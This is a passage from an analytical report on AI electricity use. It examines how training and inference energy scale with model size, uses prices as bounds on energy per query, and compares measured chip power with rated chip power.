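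At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, o3's price of 30 cents per question would buy 3,000 watt-hours, and Luna's price of $0.0004 would buy 4. Each question could have used no more than that unless the company was charging less than the cost of the electricity. If o3 used 20 watt-hours and Luna used 4, energy fell fivefold while the price fell 725-fold. The prices are also consistent with a much larger fall in energy.

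Prices can also drop for reasons unrelated to electricity. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin. Investors' money can also lower prices by letting a company sell at a loss.

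Mytton cites a 75 per cent price cut by the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a sign of falling costs, but notes that it was an introductory offer. DeepSeek also permanently cut the price of text that its servers have already processed and stored, to a tenth of the old price. This second cut probably does reflect lower energy use, because the servers don't have to repeat the work.

A chip that offers better value for money does not necessarily use less energy. Amazon told investors that its Trainium2 chip offers about 30 per cent better "price performance" than comparable GPUs, and Mytton lists this as progress in hardware efficiency. But Amazon designs the chip itself, so a customer might pay less for the same computing because Amazon does not have to cover another company's profit.

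Energy use can also fall faster than price. While chips are scarce, a company can halve the energy needed for an answer without lowering its price. Price data can show which way costs are heading and set an upper limit on energy use, but a forecaster should not treat the 13-fold annual change in price as the change in energy per token.

### Better chips, higher power

AI machines have become more efficient, but their power draw has not fallen. Between 2017 and 2025, computing per watt rose 29-fold, but the rated power of a Google pod of AI chips rose 123-fold, because pods grew 36-fold, from 256 chips to 9,216, and the rated power per chip rose about 3.4-fold.

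An Ironwood pod can do in 24 seconds what the 2017 pod did in a day, if both run at peak speed. It draws 123 times the power for 1/3,600 of the time, so the job takes about 1/29 of the energy. Electricity use falls only if the owner then leaves the machine idle or switches it off, but companies usually keep machines this expensive busy.

The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers, meaning the power they use in a given space, rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and it expects another fourfold rise by 2027. Computing per watt rose only about four- or fivefold between 2020 and 2025. The same floor space now holds machines that do perhaps 40 to 60 times as much computing and need 11 times as much power.

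This is also why a count of chips can mislead. Smith and colleagues found that market analysts had cut some forecasts of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half while raising their revenue forecasts. They conclude that buyers are moving to fewer but more expensive and more powerful chips. A forecaster who combined the new, lower count with the old wattage per chip would have cut projected electricity use by up to half, even though the amount of computing on order had not fallen.

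Demand for computing has also grown faster than efficiency at the scale of whole data centres. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while hardware efficiency has taken about two years to double.

### Five years at three rates

The choice of rate matters more for a five-year forecast than for next year's. The table shows the energy use of an invented workload that starts at 100 TWh a year, with the number and type of tasks held constant and the energy per task falling by 2, 35 or 90 per cent a year. The lowest rate is the middle of the range Chen and colleagues used, and the highest is the IEA's tenfold fall.

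| Yearly cut in energy per task | TWh after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Growth in work that keeps use at 100 TWh after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 94 | 90 | 1.1-fold |
| 35% | 65 | 27 | 12 | 8.6-fold |
| 90% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100,000-fold |

Cutting the energy needed for a task by 35 per cent a year requires computing per joule to rise by 54 per cent a year, which is faster than chips alone have delivered. A 35 per cent annual gain in computing per joule cuts energy by only 26 per cent a year. A forecaster who misreads that gain as a 35 per cent cut would project that 100 TWh falls to 12 TWh after five years, when the correct figure is 22 TWh.

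If energy per task falls by 90 per cent a year, the whole workload ends up using 0.001 TWh, which a 100-megawatt data centre would use in ten hours. Small differences between fast rates also compound, so after five years energy per task is nearly four times lower if it falls 13-fold a year than if it falls tenfold.

No operator's electricity use will follow the bottom row, because users will ask for more as prices fall (the rebound effect) and move to heavier tasks. The tenfold rate is also unlikely to hold for any one task. If it held for two years and then slowed to 4.7-fold, the pace that Roodman and Bye found for the price of older abilities, the workload would use about 0.01 TWh in the fifth year, ten times the figure in the table. At such rates, today's tasks would still contribute very little to electricity use in 2031, so a forecast for that year depends almost entirely on its assumptions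 about new work.

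## Does training energy grow faster than model size?

The claim that energy use grows faster than model size has its best support in training. Training energy grows roughly with the square of model size if developers increase the training data in step with the model, but only about in proportion to model size if they keep the data the same.

### Where the square comes from

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. For each token, the computer runs the text through the model, which takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

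**Training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

*Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for its training, and the developers' detailed estimate was 7 per cent higher, at 6.74 × 10²⁴. Dividing the number of operations by the number the hardware performs per joule gives the training energy.

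The rule does not link parameters to tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, provides that link. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models to learn how to split a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more data. They found that the two should grow in equal proportion, so when the model doubles in size, the number of training tokens should double too.

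*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) sets out the formula behind this advice, in which loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

**Loss = floor + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

The floor is the error that no model can remove. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from experiments. Enlarging the model shrinks the second term and adding data shrinks the third, both with diminishing returns, so using the whole computing budget on either one is wasteful. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that α and β are nearly equal. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is then almost the same at every budget, at (B ÷ A)^(1/α). With α at 0.35 and B at 2.85 times A, that is about 20 tokens per parameter.

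At 20 tokens per parameter, the rule of thumb gives 120 × N², so computation grows with the square of model size. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A model ten times larger would need 14 trillion tokens and 100 times the computation. If chips did 35 per cent more computing per joule each year, the middle of the IEA's range, they would take about 15 years to offset the hundredfold increase in computation, compared with under eight years for a tenfold increase.

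Some developers have scaled their models this way. Meta trained its largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, and its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion, on about 15 trillion. The newer model is 5.8 times as large and had 7.5 times the data, so by the rule it took about 43 times the computation. The scaling exponent is the power b in "energy grows as size to the power b". It equals the logarithm of the energy ratio divided by the logarithm of the size ratio. Using the computation ratio in place of the energy ratio gives an exponent of 2.1 here.

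But the Chinchilla result is advice on how to use a given amount of training computation, and developers don't have to follow it. Before 2022, most used less text per parameter than it recommends. Models such as GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had only one or two training tokens per parameter, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, a model four times its size, and Chinchilla performed better. Developers can also run short of new text, and repeating old text helps less each time.

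### The same data, a larger model

If the amount of training data is fixed, the rule of thumb predicts an exponent of 1. We can test this on four model families whose developers trained different sizes on the same number of tokens.

| Models compared | Training tokens | Size ratio | Energy ratio | Exponent | Basis for energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo test models, 20 million to 700 million parameters | 1.7 trillion | 35 | 10 | 0.65 | Measured chip power |
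| Llama 3.1, 8 billion to 405 billion | about 15 trillion | 51 | 21 | 0.78 | Chip-hours at rated power |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion to 32 billion | 6 trillion | 4.6 | 4.7 | 1.02 | Measured chip power |
| Llama 2, 7 billion to 13 billion | 2 trillion | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.12 | Chip-hours at rated power |

The Olmo 3 pair is the cleanest test. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured GPU power more than once a second while the Allen Institute for AI trained both models on one cluster of Nvidia H100 chips. They added estimates for the rest of the servers and the building. The main training run took 304 megawatt-hours for the smaller model and 1,423 for the larger. Each chip drew 620 to 649 watts throughout, so almost all of the difference came from the number of hours the chips ran.

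The Llama 3.1 figures cover a much wider range of sizes but are rougher. According to Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, training took 1.46 million GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model, 7.0 million for the 70-billion-parameter model and 30.84 million for the 405-billion-parameter model. The exponent is 0.72 between the two smaller models and 0.84 between the two larger. Meta assumed that every chip drew its rated 700 watts, so the energy figures are proportional to GPU-hours.

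Growth looks slower than linear because the computation the rule predicts per GPU-hour rises with model size. It works out to about 137 trillion operations per second per chip for the smallest model, 250 trillion for the middle one and 328 trillion for the largest. Either the chips were busier training the larger models, or Meta's total for the smallest includes work beyond the main run. If the less busy chips also drew less power, the true energy exponent is closer to 1 than the one calculated from the card.

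The same effect probably explains the low exponent for the tiny OLMo models, since a model with 20 million parameters can hardly keep an H100 busy. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports the OLMo measurements and also lists the Llama 2 figures.

Some published energy figures are based on the assumption that energy use grows linearly with model size, so they cannot be used to test whether it does. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2022) covers four Arabic language models trained on the same 150 billion tokens. The developers calculated the computation from the rule of thumb and assumed about the same speed per chip for all four. As a result, the largest model's share of the energy, 55 per cent, is close to its share of the parameters.

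Energy could still grow a little faster than model size because larger models need more chips, which spend time exchanging results. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that training one weather-forecasting model used 116 kilowatt-hours on 4 H100s and 174 on 32, about 50 per cent more. The model stayed the same size, so each of the 32 chips had less to do at a time. A larger model would give each chip more work, and the Olmo 3 result suggests that any extra energy used by adding chips is small at 32 billion parameters. Nobody has published comparable measurements for the largest models, which train on tens of thousands of chips.

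Other choices can affect training energy as much as model size does. For *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues trained an image classifier on one server. Raising the number of images processed at a time from 512 to 4,096 cut training energy to a quarter.

### A fit across 26 models

Another approach is to collect reported training energy from many developers and fit a curve. Chen, Gao and Zou (2026) did this in *Green AI Carbon Optimizer* for 26 models with between 65 million and 2 trillion parameters. They found:

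**Training energy in kilowatt-hours = 0.000147 × parameters^0.878**

On this fit, doubling a model's size raises its training energy by 84 per cent, and a tenfold increase in size raises it about 7.6-fold. Size accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation in energy on a logarithmic scale (R-squared = 0.854). When the researchers fitted the curve to part of the sample and predicted the rest, R-squared fell to 0.764, and the predictions were typically off by about a factor of two.

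The exponent is below 1, but it does not isolate the effect of size. Energy depends on parameters, tokens and operations per joule, so the fitted exponent is 1, plus the rate at which data rises with size in the sample, minus the rate at which hardware efficiency rises with size. Larger models tend to be newer, so they tend to be trained on more efficient chips, which lowers the exponent, and on more text, which raises it. A sample with more models from 2020, when developers made models large but gave them little data, would produce a different exponent.

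The fit does badly on recent models. It predicts 0.49 gigawatt-hours for a model with 70 billion parameters and 2.3 for one with 405 billion. Multiplying Meta's GPU-hours by 700 watts gives 4.9 and 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the Llama 3.1 models of those sizes, about ten times as much in both cases. The fit gets the ratio between the two models about right but underestimates both, as one would expect if newer models train on far more data than the typical model in the sample.

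The energy data also have problems. Where developers reported only carbon emissions, Chen, Gao and Zou converted them to electricity at a flat 500 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The Texas grid that supplied the Olmo 3 cluster emits 332 grams, so the conversion would understate that model's energy use by a third. The error would be much larger for a model trained on hydropower, such as Apertus. The researchers acknowledge that their sources used different methods.

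An error in the exponent matters a great deal in a long forecast. In Chen, Gao and Zou's highest scenario, which reaches 1,436 TWh in 2030, model size doubles every year, so models are 64 times larger after six years. Before any gain in hardware efficiency, the energy of a training run would rise 39-fold with an exponent of 0.878 and about 4,100-fold with an exponent of 2.

### What has loosened the link since 2022

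In mixture-of-experts models, computation depends on the number of parameters active for each token rather than the total. Morrison, Na and colleagues trained one with 7 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active. It used about 10.8 megawatt-hours per trillion training tokens, compared with 10 for a dense model with 1 billion parameters and 39 for a dense model with 7 billion. The researchers attribute the small excess over the 1-billion model to choosing which experts process each token.

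Meta's Llama 4 models show the same pattern at a larger scale. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick 400 billion, but both activate 17 billion per token. Training took 5.0 million GPU-hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick, according to Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page, which reproduces Meta's model card. Maverick took fewer GPU-hours mostly because it was trained on less text. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists about 22 trillion training tokens for Maverick and 40 trillion for Scout.

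Scout took about 125,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens and Maverick about 108,000, compared with about 467,000 for the dense Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. The Llama 4 models have 24 per cent as many active parameters as that model and used 23 to 27 per cent as many GPU-hours per token, so computing time follows active parameters closely. The match may be partly coincidence, because Meta says it used less precise 8-bit arithmetic to train Llama 4 more efficiently.

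Developers have also stopped setting the amount of training data for small models in proportion to their size. A model trained on far more text than the Chinchilla guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter takes more computation to train, but it performs better for its size and still takes little computation to run, which makes the extra training worthwhile if millions of people use it. Llama 3.1's smallest model had about 1,900 training tokens per parameter, against 214 for the middle one and 37 for the largest. Under the Chinchilla guideline, the smallest would have needed 160 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of what Meta used.

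Training energy can rise sharply even when model size changes little. Morrison, Na and colleagues list 81 megawatt-hours for Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model. Based on Meta's assumptions, Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter model used about 1,000 megawatt-hours, more than 12 times as much for a model 14 per cent larger. A forecaster who scaled training energy in proportion to model size would have missed nearly all of that increase.

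The third change is reinforcement learning after the main run, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Writing the attempts uses most of the energy. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, the attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. Morrison, Smith and Strubell estimate that the training specific to this version used 98 megawatt-hours, 17 times as much as the training specific to the version that answers directly. The model that both versions share took far more energy, at 1,515 megawatt-hours.

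The energy used for reinforcement learning has no fixed relation to model size either. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters multiplied this extra training energy by 11.6 for the reasoning versions and by only 1.2 for the direct ones, which correspond to scaling exponents of 1.6 and 0.1. The difference comes mainly from how much text each model wrote and learned from. In this stage, the larger reasoning model learned from 18.7 billion tokens and the smaller one from 8.7 billion, while the larger direct model learned from slightly fewer tokens than the smaller one.

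Final training runs may use less than half of a developer's electricity. Morrison, Smith and Strubell put the whole Olmo 3 project at about 12.3 gigawatt-hours, of which the final runs took 1.9. Experiments, failed runs and the generation of synthetic training data used the rest. Excluding the synthetic data, development took 81 per cent of GPU energy, up from about a third in the earlier OLMo project, where development used 459 megawatt-hours and the final runs 913. More stages of training mean more settings to try out. Olmo 3 is a research project, but the researchers cite an estimate from financial disclosures that final runs take only 10 to 23 per cent of research computing at three large AI companies.

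A model of the same size can take much less energy to train the second time if developers build on the existing model instead of starting again. The Apertus team did so for its next version, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) puts the main training at about 1.1 gigawatt-hours, against roughly 5 for the original. That comparison overstates the saving, because the 5 gigawatt-hours assume 90 days on 4,096 chips with all interruptions included, while the 1.1 covers only logged computing time. At the same assumed power, the 6 million GPU-hours logged for the original come to about 3.4 gigawatt-hours, so the saving is closer to two-thirds than four-fifths.

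### Rated power and measured power

Few developers meter their training runs, so most published figures come from multiplying chip-hours or server-hours by the manufacturer's power rating. Latif and colleagues measured the power draw of a server with eight H100 chips at Brookhaven National Laboratory. It drew at most about 8.4 kilowatts, 18 per cent below Nvidia's 10.2-kilowatt rating, even with the chips nearly fully busy.

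Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*. They combined the Brookhaven data with public measurements of clusters of up to 64 servers from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a computing company. Averaged over a whole run, no workload drew more than 76 per cent of the server's rated power. Language models drew the most, at 7.7 to 7.8 kilowatts per server.

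The usual shortcuts are wrong in opposite directions:

- Multiplying server-hours by the server's 10.2-kilowatt rating overstates energy, with an average error of about 37 per cent across the workloads.
- Multiplying GPU-hours by the chip's 700-watt rating understates it, with an average error of about 27 per cent, because it leaves out processors, memory, networking and fans.

Newkirk and colleagues predict a server's power by starting from its idle power and adding a term that rises with the number of operations per server and then levels off. The method's average error was about 11 per cent. They rejected parameter count as a predictor because different model designs need different amounts of computation per parameter.

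They give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days. Their method gives 49 gigawatt-hours, including cooling and power losses. Using the servers' rated power gives 68, and using the chips' rated power would give about 38. An employee of a Virginia electricity utility told them that the biggest problem with AI training sites is not knowing how much power a site advertised as 100 megawatts will actually draw.

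Meta's Llama 3.1 energy figures are probably too low because they are based on the chips' rated power. Newkirk and colleagues' method gives 7.3 kilowatts per server for their example. At that power, training the 405-billion-parameter model took about 28 gigawatt-hours before cooling, instead of 21.6. This error shifts the figures for all three Llama models by a similar proportion, so it barely changes the exponent. It is also much smaller than the tenfold error that comes from assuming that data grows with model size when it does not.

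The H100 measurements cover conventional training, in which the chips stay busy. During reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, the chips generating the model's attempts drew about 600 watts each, but the chips updating the model drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for that text. Using the 700-watt rating for the chips updating the model would overstate their energy use three- to fivefold.

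## Does the energy of an answer grow faster than model size?

In most published measurements, the energy of an answer grows in proportion to model size or more slowly. Two of the studies that found slower growth call it "super-linear" or "exponential", which contradicts their own measurements. In one set of figures, energy did grow faster than size between models of 24 and 70 billion parameters, probably because the larger model does not fit on one chip.

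### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes all the prompt's tokens together. Then it generates the answer one token at a time, running the whole model again for each new token. To avoid reprocessing earlier tokens at every step, the chip stores their intermediate results in a key-value cache.

The arithmetic for each token is almost proportional to the number of parameters the model uses for it. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, count the operations layer by layer. Nearly all the parameters are entries in large tables of numbers, and processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per entry. A dense model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, and one with 70 billion needs about 140 billion. Looking back at earlier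 tokens takes extra work that grows with the length of the text, but by the same count it adds only about 5 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B when the text is 1,000 tokens long.

In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters add to the arithmetic. If energy use were proportional to the amount of arithmetic, the scaling exponent would be 1 for dense models, and total size would not matter for mixture-of-experts models.

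Fetching parameters from memory also takes energy. When processing a prompt, a chip fetches each parameter once and applies it to every token. When generating an answer, it fetches them all again for each new token. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied the part of Llama 3 8B that holds most of its parameters. They measured about 95 operations per byte fetched during prompt processing and about 8 during generation. Arithmetic speed therefore limits how fast the chip processes the prompt, while memory speed limits how fast it generates the answer.

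In their tests, writing the answer used nearly all the energy. With the answer fixed at 256 tokens, lengthening the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens left the energy at about 440 joules. When the researchers lengthened the answer instead, each extra token added about 1.72 joules. Their method could hardly have detected the energy used to read the prompt, because a 7-billion-parameter model read 2,048 tokens in about 64 milliseconds and they sampled the power only every 100 milliseconds. But even at the chip's full 400 watts, reading would have used only about 26 joules, or 6 per cent of the total. Reading takes a larger share when a server handles many requests at once, because the requests then share the energy used to fetch parameters for writing.

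### Why energy does not follow arithmetic exactly

Chips and servers draw power just by being on, and this fixed energy is a larger share of the total for smaller models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every token uses 0.2 joules of fixed energy whatever the model, plus 0.05 joules per billion parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters would use 0.25 joules per token, and one with 70 billion would use 3.7. Energy per token would rise about 15-fold for a 70-fold increase in size, an exponent of 0.63, even though each added parameter uses the same amount of energy.

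Reading the key-value cache also lowers the exponent. The amount of cached data per token grows with the number of layers and the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model), while parameter count grows with the number of layers and the square of the width. Doubling both gives the model eight times the parameters but only four times the cached data to read for each earlier token.

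Using more chips can raise the exponent. When a model is too big for one chip's memory, the operator has to split it across several. The chips then spend time and energy exchanging results, and each extra chip adds its own fixed power draw.

### Slow growth under the wrong name

In the most controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters each read 64 tokens and write 256 on one Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100. Energy grew as size to the power 0.91, slightly more slowly than size. A straight line of 28 joules plus 58 joules per billion parameters fitted almost as well. The larger models drew more power and took longer.

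The researchers subtracted the chip's idle power before calculating the energy, so the exponent of 0.91 describes only the extra electricity a busy chip uses. Including idle power would have lowered the exponent, because idle energy depends only on running time, which must have risen less steeply than energy, since power above idle also rose with model size. A server's total electricity use would therefore grow more slowly than the exponent suggests.

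In *TokenPowerBench*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the energy use of processors and memory as well as GPUs, on a server with four H100s running open models on sets of ready-made prompts. Within the Llama 3 family, energy per token rose 7.3-fold from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 0.47.

Yet Niu and colleagues write that "energy rises faster than the parameter count" within each family. They call the Llama result a "super-linear trend" and attribute it to the extra memory traffic of larger models. Super-linear growth would have meant a rise of more than 70-fold. Larger models may well use extra energy for memory traffic, but something else more than offset it in this experiment, most likely the fixed power of a four-chip server that a model with 1 billion parameters barely occupies. A forecaster who relied on the paper's wording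 would expect a model ten times larger to use more than ten times the energy per token, whereas an exponent of 0.47 implies about three times as much.

Sánchez-Mompó, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *Green MLOps to Green GenOps*, found even slower growth. They ran Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on a server with two H100s, stored the parameters as 8-bit numbers, and sent each model real questions that people had asked chatbots. At ten requests a second, the chips used nearly three times as much energy per request for the largest model as for the smallest, which gives an exponent of about 0.26. The researchers write of "exponential growth in computational demand" because energy rose only a little across the three small models and then jumped. But the last step, from 8 to 70 billion parameters, is a ninefold increase in size, so even slow growth would produce a visible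 jump.

The test at ten requests a second was also uneven, because that was the most the 70-billion-parameter model could handle, while the smallest model could handle 40 and so left much of the server unused. If the server drew the same power at each model's limit, the larger model would use four times the energy per request, which still gives an exponent of only 0.33. The smaller models also wrote longer answers, which raised their energy per request and narrowed the gap. The researchers' summary, that larger models do not necessarily use more energy when the hardware is lightly loaded, is more accurate than their description of the jump.

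### When a model outgrows its chip

The best evidence that energy grows faster than model size comes from measurements by Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas, quoted in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026). For a request with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, a model with 8 billion parameters used 0.0093 watt-hours, one with 24 billion used 0.026 and one with 70 billion used 0.179. From the smallest to the largest, energy rose 19-fold for 8.75 times the parameters, which means it scaled as the parameter count raised to the power 1.37.

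Energy per answer grows faster than model size only in the upper part of the range. The exponent is 0.95 between 8 and 24 billion parameters and 1.79 between 24 and 70 billion. Another model, with 72 billion parameters, used 30 per cent more energy than the 70-billion one. The exact exponent therefore depends on the choice of large model, but it is well above 1 with either.

Memory is a plausible explanation. At 16 bits each, 24 billion parameters take up 48 gigabytes and fit on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes. Seventy billion take up 140 gigabytes and need at least two H100s. This remains an inference, because Vartziotis and colleagues do not give the number of chips behind each measurement. In the two earlier experiments, energy use did not grow super-linearly across Llama models covering the same range of sizes, but each server used the same number of chips for every model. If an operator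 gives each model only as many chips as it needs, energy use can jump when a larger model requires more chips.

| Measurements | Models | Chips | Growth in size | Growth in energy | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion | One A100 | 28-fold | 21-fold | 0.91 |
| Niu and colleagues | Llama 3, 1 to 70 billion | Server with four H100s | 70-fold | 7.3-fold | 0.47 |
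| Sánchez-Mompó and colleagues | Llama 3, 1 to 70 billion | Server with two H100s | 70-fold | About 3-fold | 0.26 |
| Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas | 8 to 24 billion | Not stated | 3-fold | 2.8-fold | 0.95 |
| Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas | 24 to 70 billion | Not stated | 2.9-fold | 6.8-fold | 1.79 |

Other experiments isolated the effect of extra chips by keeping the model the same. Wang and colleagues ran a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on one, two and four A100s, for a chat request of 64 tokens in and 128 out. One chip generated 22.2 tokens a second. Two chips that shared the work within each layer generated 20.5, and four generated 18.6, because communication took up more than 60 per cent of the generation time. The researchers measured speed but not energy use. If each of the four chips had drawn as much power as the single one, energy per token would have risen almost fivefold.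 The true increase was probably smaller, since the chips spent much of their time waiting.

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) metered the chips while testing 46 models on H100s and the newer B200. Adding chips while keeping the number of simultaneous requests the same raised energy per token in every case on the B200 and in 93 per cent of cases on the H100. But extra chips also add memory, which lets a server handle more requests at once. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B could handle 64 simultaneous requests on one H100 and 2,048 on two. At its most efficient setting, the pair used 68 per cent less energy per token than the single chip.

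A jump in energy when a model outgrows a chip's memory therefore does not show that energy generally grows super-linearly with model size. The size at which the jump occurs also changes with each generation of hardware. At 16 bits per parameter, an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory holds at most 40 billion parameters and a B200 with 180 gigabytes holds at most 90 billion, leaving no room for the key-value cache. Storing parameters in 8 bits doubles both limits. The claim by Chen and colleagues that AI's energy demand "scales super-linearly with model size" could hold if models keep outgrowing their chips, but their forecast does not model chip memory.

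### Models that use only some of their parameters

In a dense model, the arithmetic per token and the memory the model fills grow together, but mixture-of-experts models separate them. Energy use closely followed the number of active parameters in training, but the connection is looser for inference.

Chung and colleagues compared five models from the Qwen 3 family on graduate-level science questions, running each on B200 GPUs at its most efficient settings. Among the three dense models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, energy per token rose with size. The largest of these used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. A forecaster who scaled energy in proportion to active parameters would have expected the dense model to use about ten times as much.

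The other mixture-of-experts model had 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. It did less arithmetic per token than the dense 32-billion model but used more energy, because it needed more chips to hold its parameters. Chung and colleagues expect that a dense model of 235 billion parameters would use far more energy, though they did not test one. An estimate based only on active parameters would therefore wrongly suggest that the 235-billion model uses less energy than the dense 32-billion one, while one based only on total parameters would greatly overstate the energy use of both mixture-of-experts models.

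Timings by Wang and colleagues help to explain why the saving falls short of the reduction in arithmetic. The 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model processed prompts 4.56 times faster than an older dense model with 32 billion parameters, but generated text only 2.39 times faster. During generation, it spent 19 to 28 per cent of its time on routing (choosing experts for each token) and related tasks. Because tokens go to different experts, each expert also handles only a few at a time, so the chip makes little use of each set of parameters it fetches from memory.

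Niu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for Mixtral 8×7B, which uses two of the eight experts in each layer for each token. It used about as much energy per token as a dense model with 8 billion parameters, but they judge its answers to be close in quality to those of a dense model with 56 billion. They estimate that using only two experts cuts energy per token by a factor of two to three compared with dense models of similar quality.

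Small devices have much less memory to spare. In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested OLMoE, which activates 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters, on an Nvidia Jetson board with 8 gigabytes of memory and a 15-watt power setting. They compared it with three dense models, storing all four in a compressed 4-bit format. OLMoE used 2.1 times as much energy per token as Llama 3.2 1B and generated text 31 per cent more slowly. On an Apple laptop with 16 gigabytes, it was only about 10 per cent slower. The researchers did not measure energy on the laptop because they did not trust its power readings.

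OLMoE used 2.1 times as much energy as the 1-billion-parameter model. Energy use proportional to active parameters would have given a ratio of 1.3, and energy use proportional to total parameters a ratio of nearly seven. The conclusion of Alfarizy and colleagues that resource use on such devices "tracks total parameters, not active ones" is therefore overstated for energy, though it is true of memory. OLMoE filled the board's 8 gigabytes and ran only because the operating system compressed some of the data. Its speed, 22.9 tokens a second, fell between those of the dense models with 1.5 billion parameters (24.6) and 2 billion (15.4). Choosing experts took less than 9 per cent of the computing time in the layers that use them, so the researchers attribute the rest of the penalty to moving data around a device with little memory.

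### A law that leaves out model size

Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues propose predicting energy from a model's design and ignoring its parameter count. Their SIMPLE law gives the energy used by the accelerator for each token written:

**Energy per token = θ₀ + θ₁ × d² × L × (in ÷ out) + θ₂ × d × L × R × (in + out ÷ 2) + θ₃ × d × L**

Here d is the model's width, L is the number of layers, and "in" and "out" are the lengths of the prompt and the answer in tokens. R is the size of the model's key-value cache relative to the original design. It is 1 for older models such as Meta's OPT, 1/4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1/7 for Qwen2 7B. The four θ values are constants that the researchers fitted once and used for every model.

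The d² term in the formula is the energy used to process the prompt, spread over the tokens of the answer. The R term is the energy used to read the cache, which grows as the text gets longer. The other two terms are the energy used to generate the next token, which stays the same throughout the answer.

The researchers fitted the law's constants to measurements of 13 dense models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, running each on one H100 that processed up to 1,024 requests at once. They sent 1,000 requests for each of the 49 combinations of seven prompt lengths and seven answer lengths, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The law's predictions were off by an average of 12 per cent, or 13 per cent when the researchers predicted the energy of a model they had left out of the fitting.

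Model size was a much worse predictor of energy use on the same data. An estimator by Zhan and colleagues, which describes a model only by its parameter count, had an average error of 45 per cent on models left out of the fitting. The one by Vartziotis and colleagues, which adds some design details, had an error of 38 per cent. Fitting a separate formula to each model brought the error below 2 per cent, but such a formula cannot predict the energy use of an unmeasured model.

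Comparing models of similar size shows why it helps to account for a model's design. Averaged over the 49 combinations, Qwen2 1.5B wrote 49 tokens per joule and OPT 1.3B wrote 21, so OPT used more than twice as much energy per token despite being slightly smaller. OPT keeps the full key-value cache, while Qwen2 keeps a sixth of it. For prompts and answers of 512 tokens, changing R from 1 to a seventh in a model otherwise like Llama 3.1 8B lowers the law's prediction from about 150 millijoules per token to about 60.

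The law also implies that energy grows more slowly than parameter count within a model family. If both width and depth double, the parameter count rises eightfold. The energy for reading the prompt also rises eightfold, but the cache term and the term with θ₃ rise only fourfold, so they scale with parameter count to the power of two-thirds. For the same 512-token request, the law gives 14 millijoules per token for Llama 3.2 1B and about 70 for Llama 3.1 8B. Going by the sizes in their names, energy per token scales with parameter count to the power of roughly 0.8.

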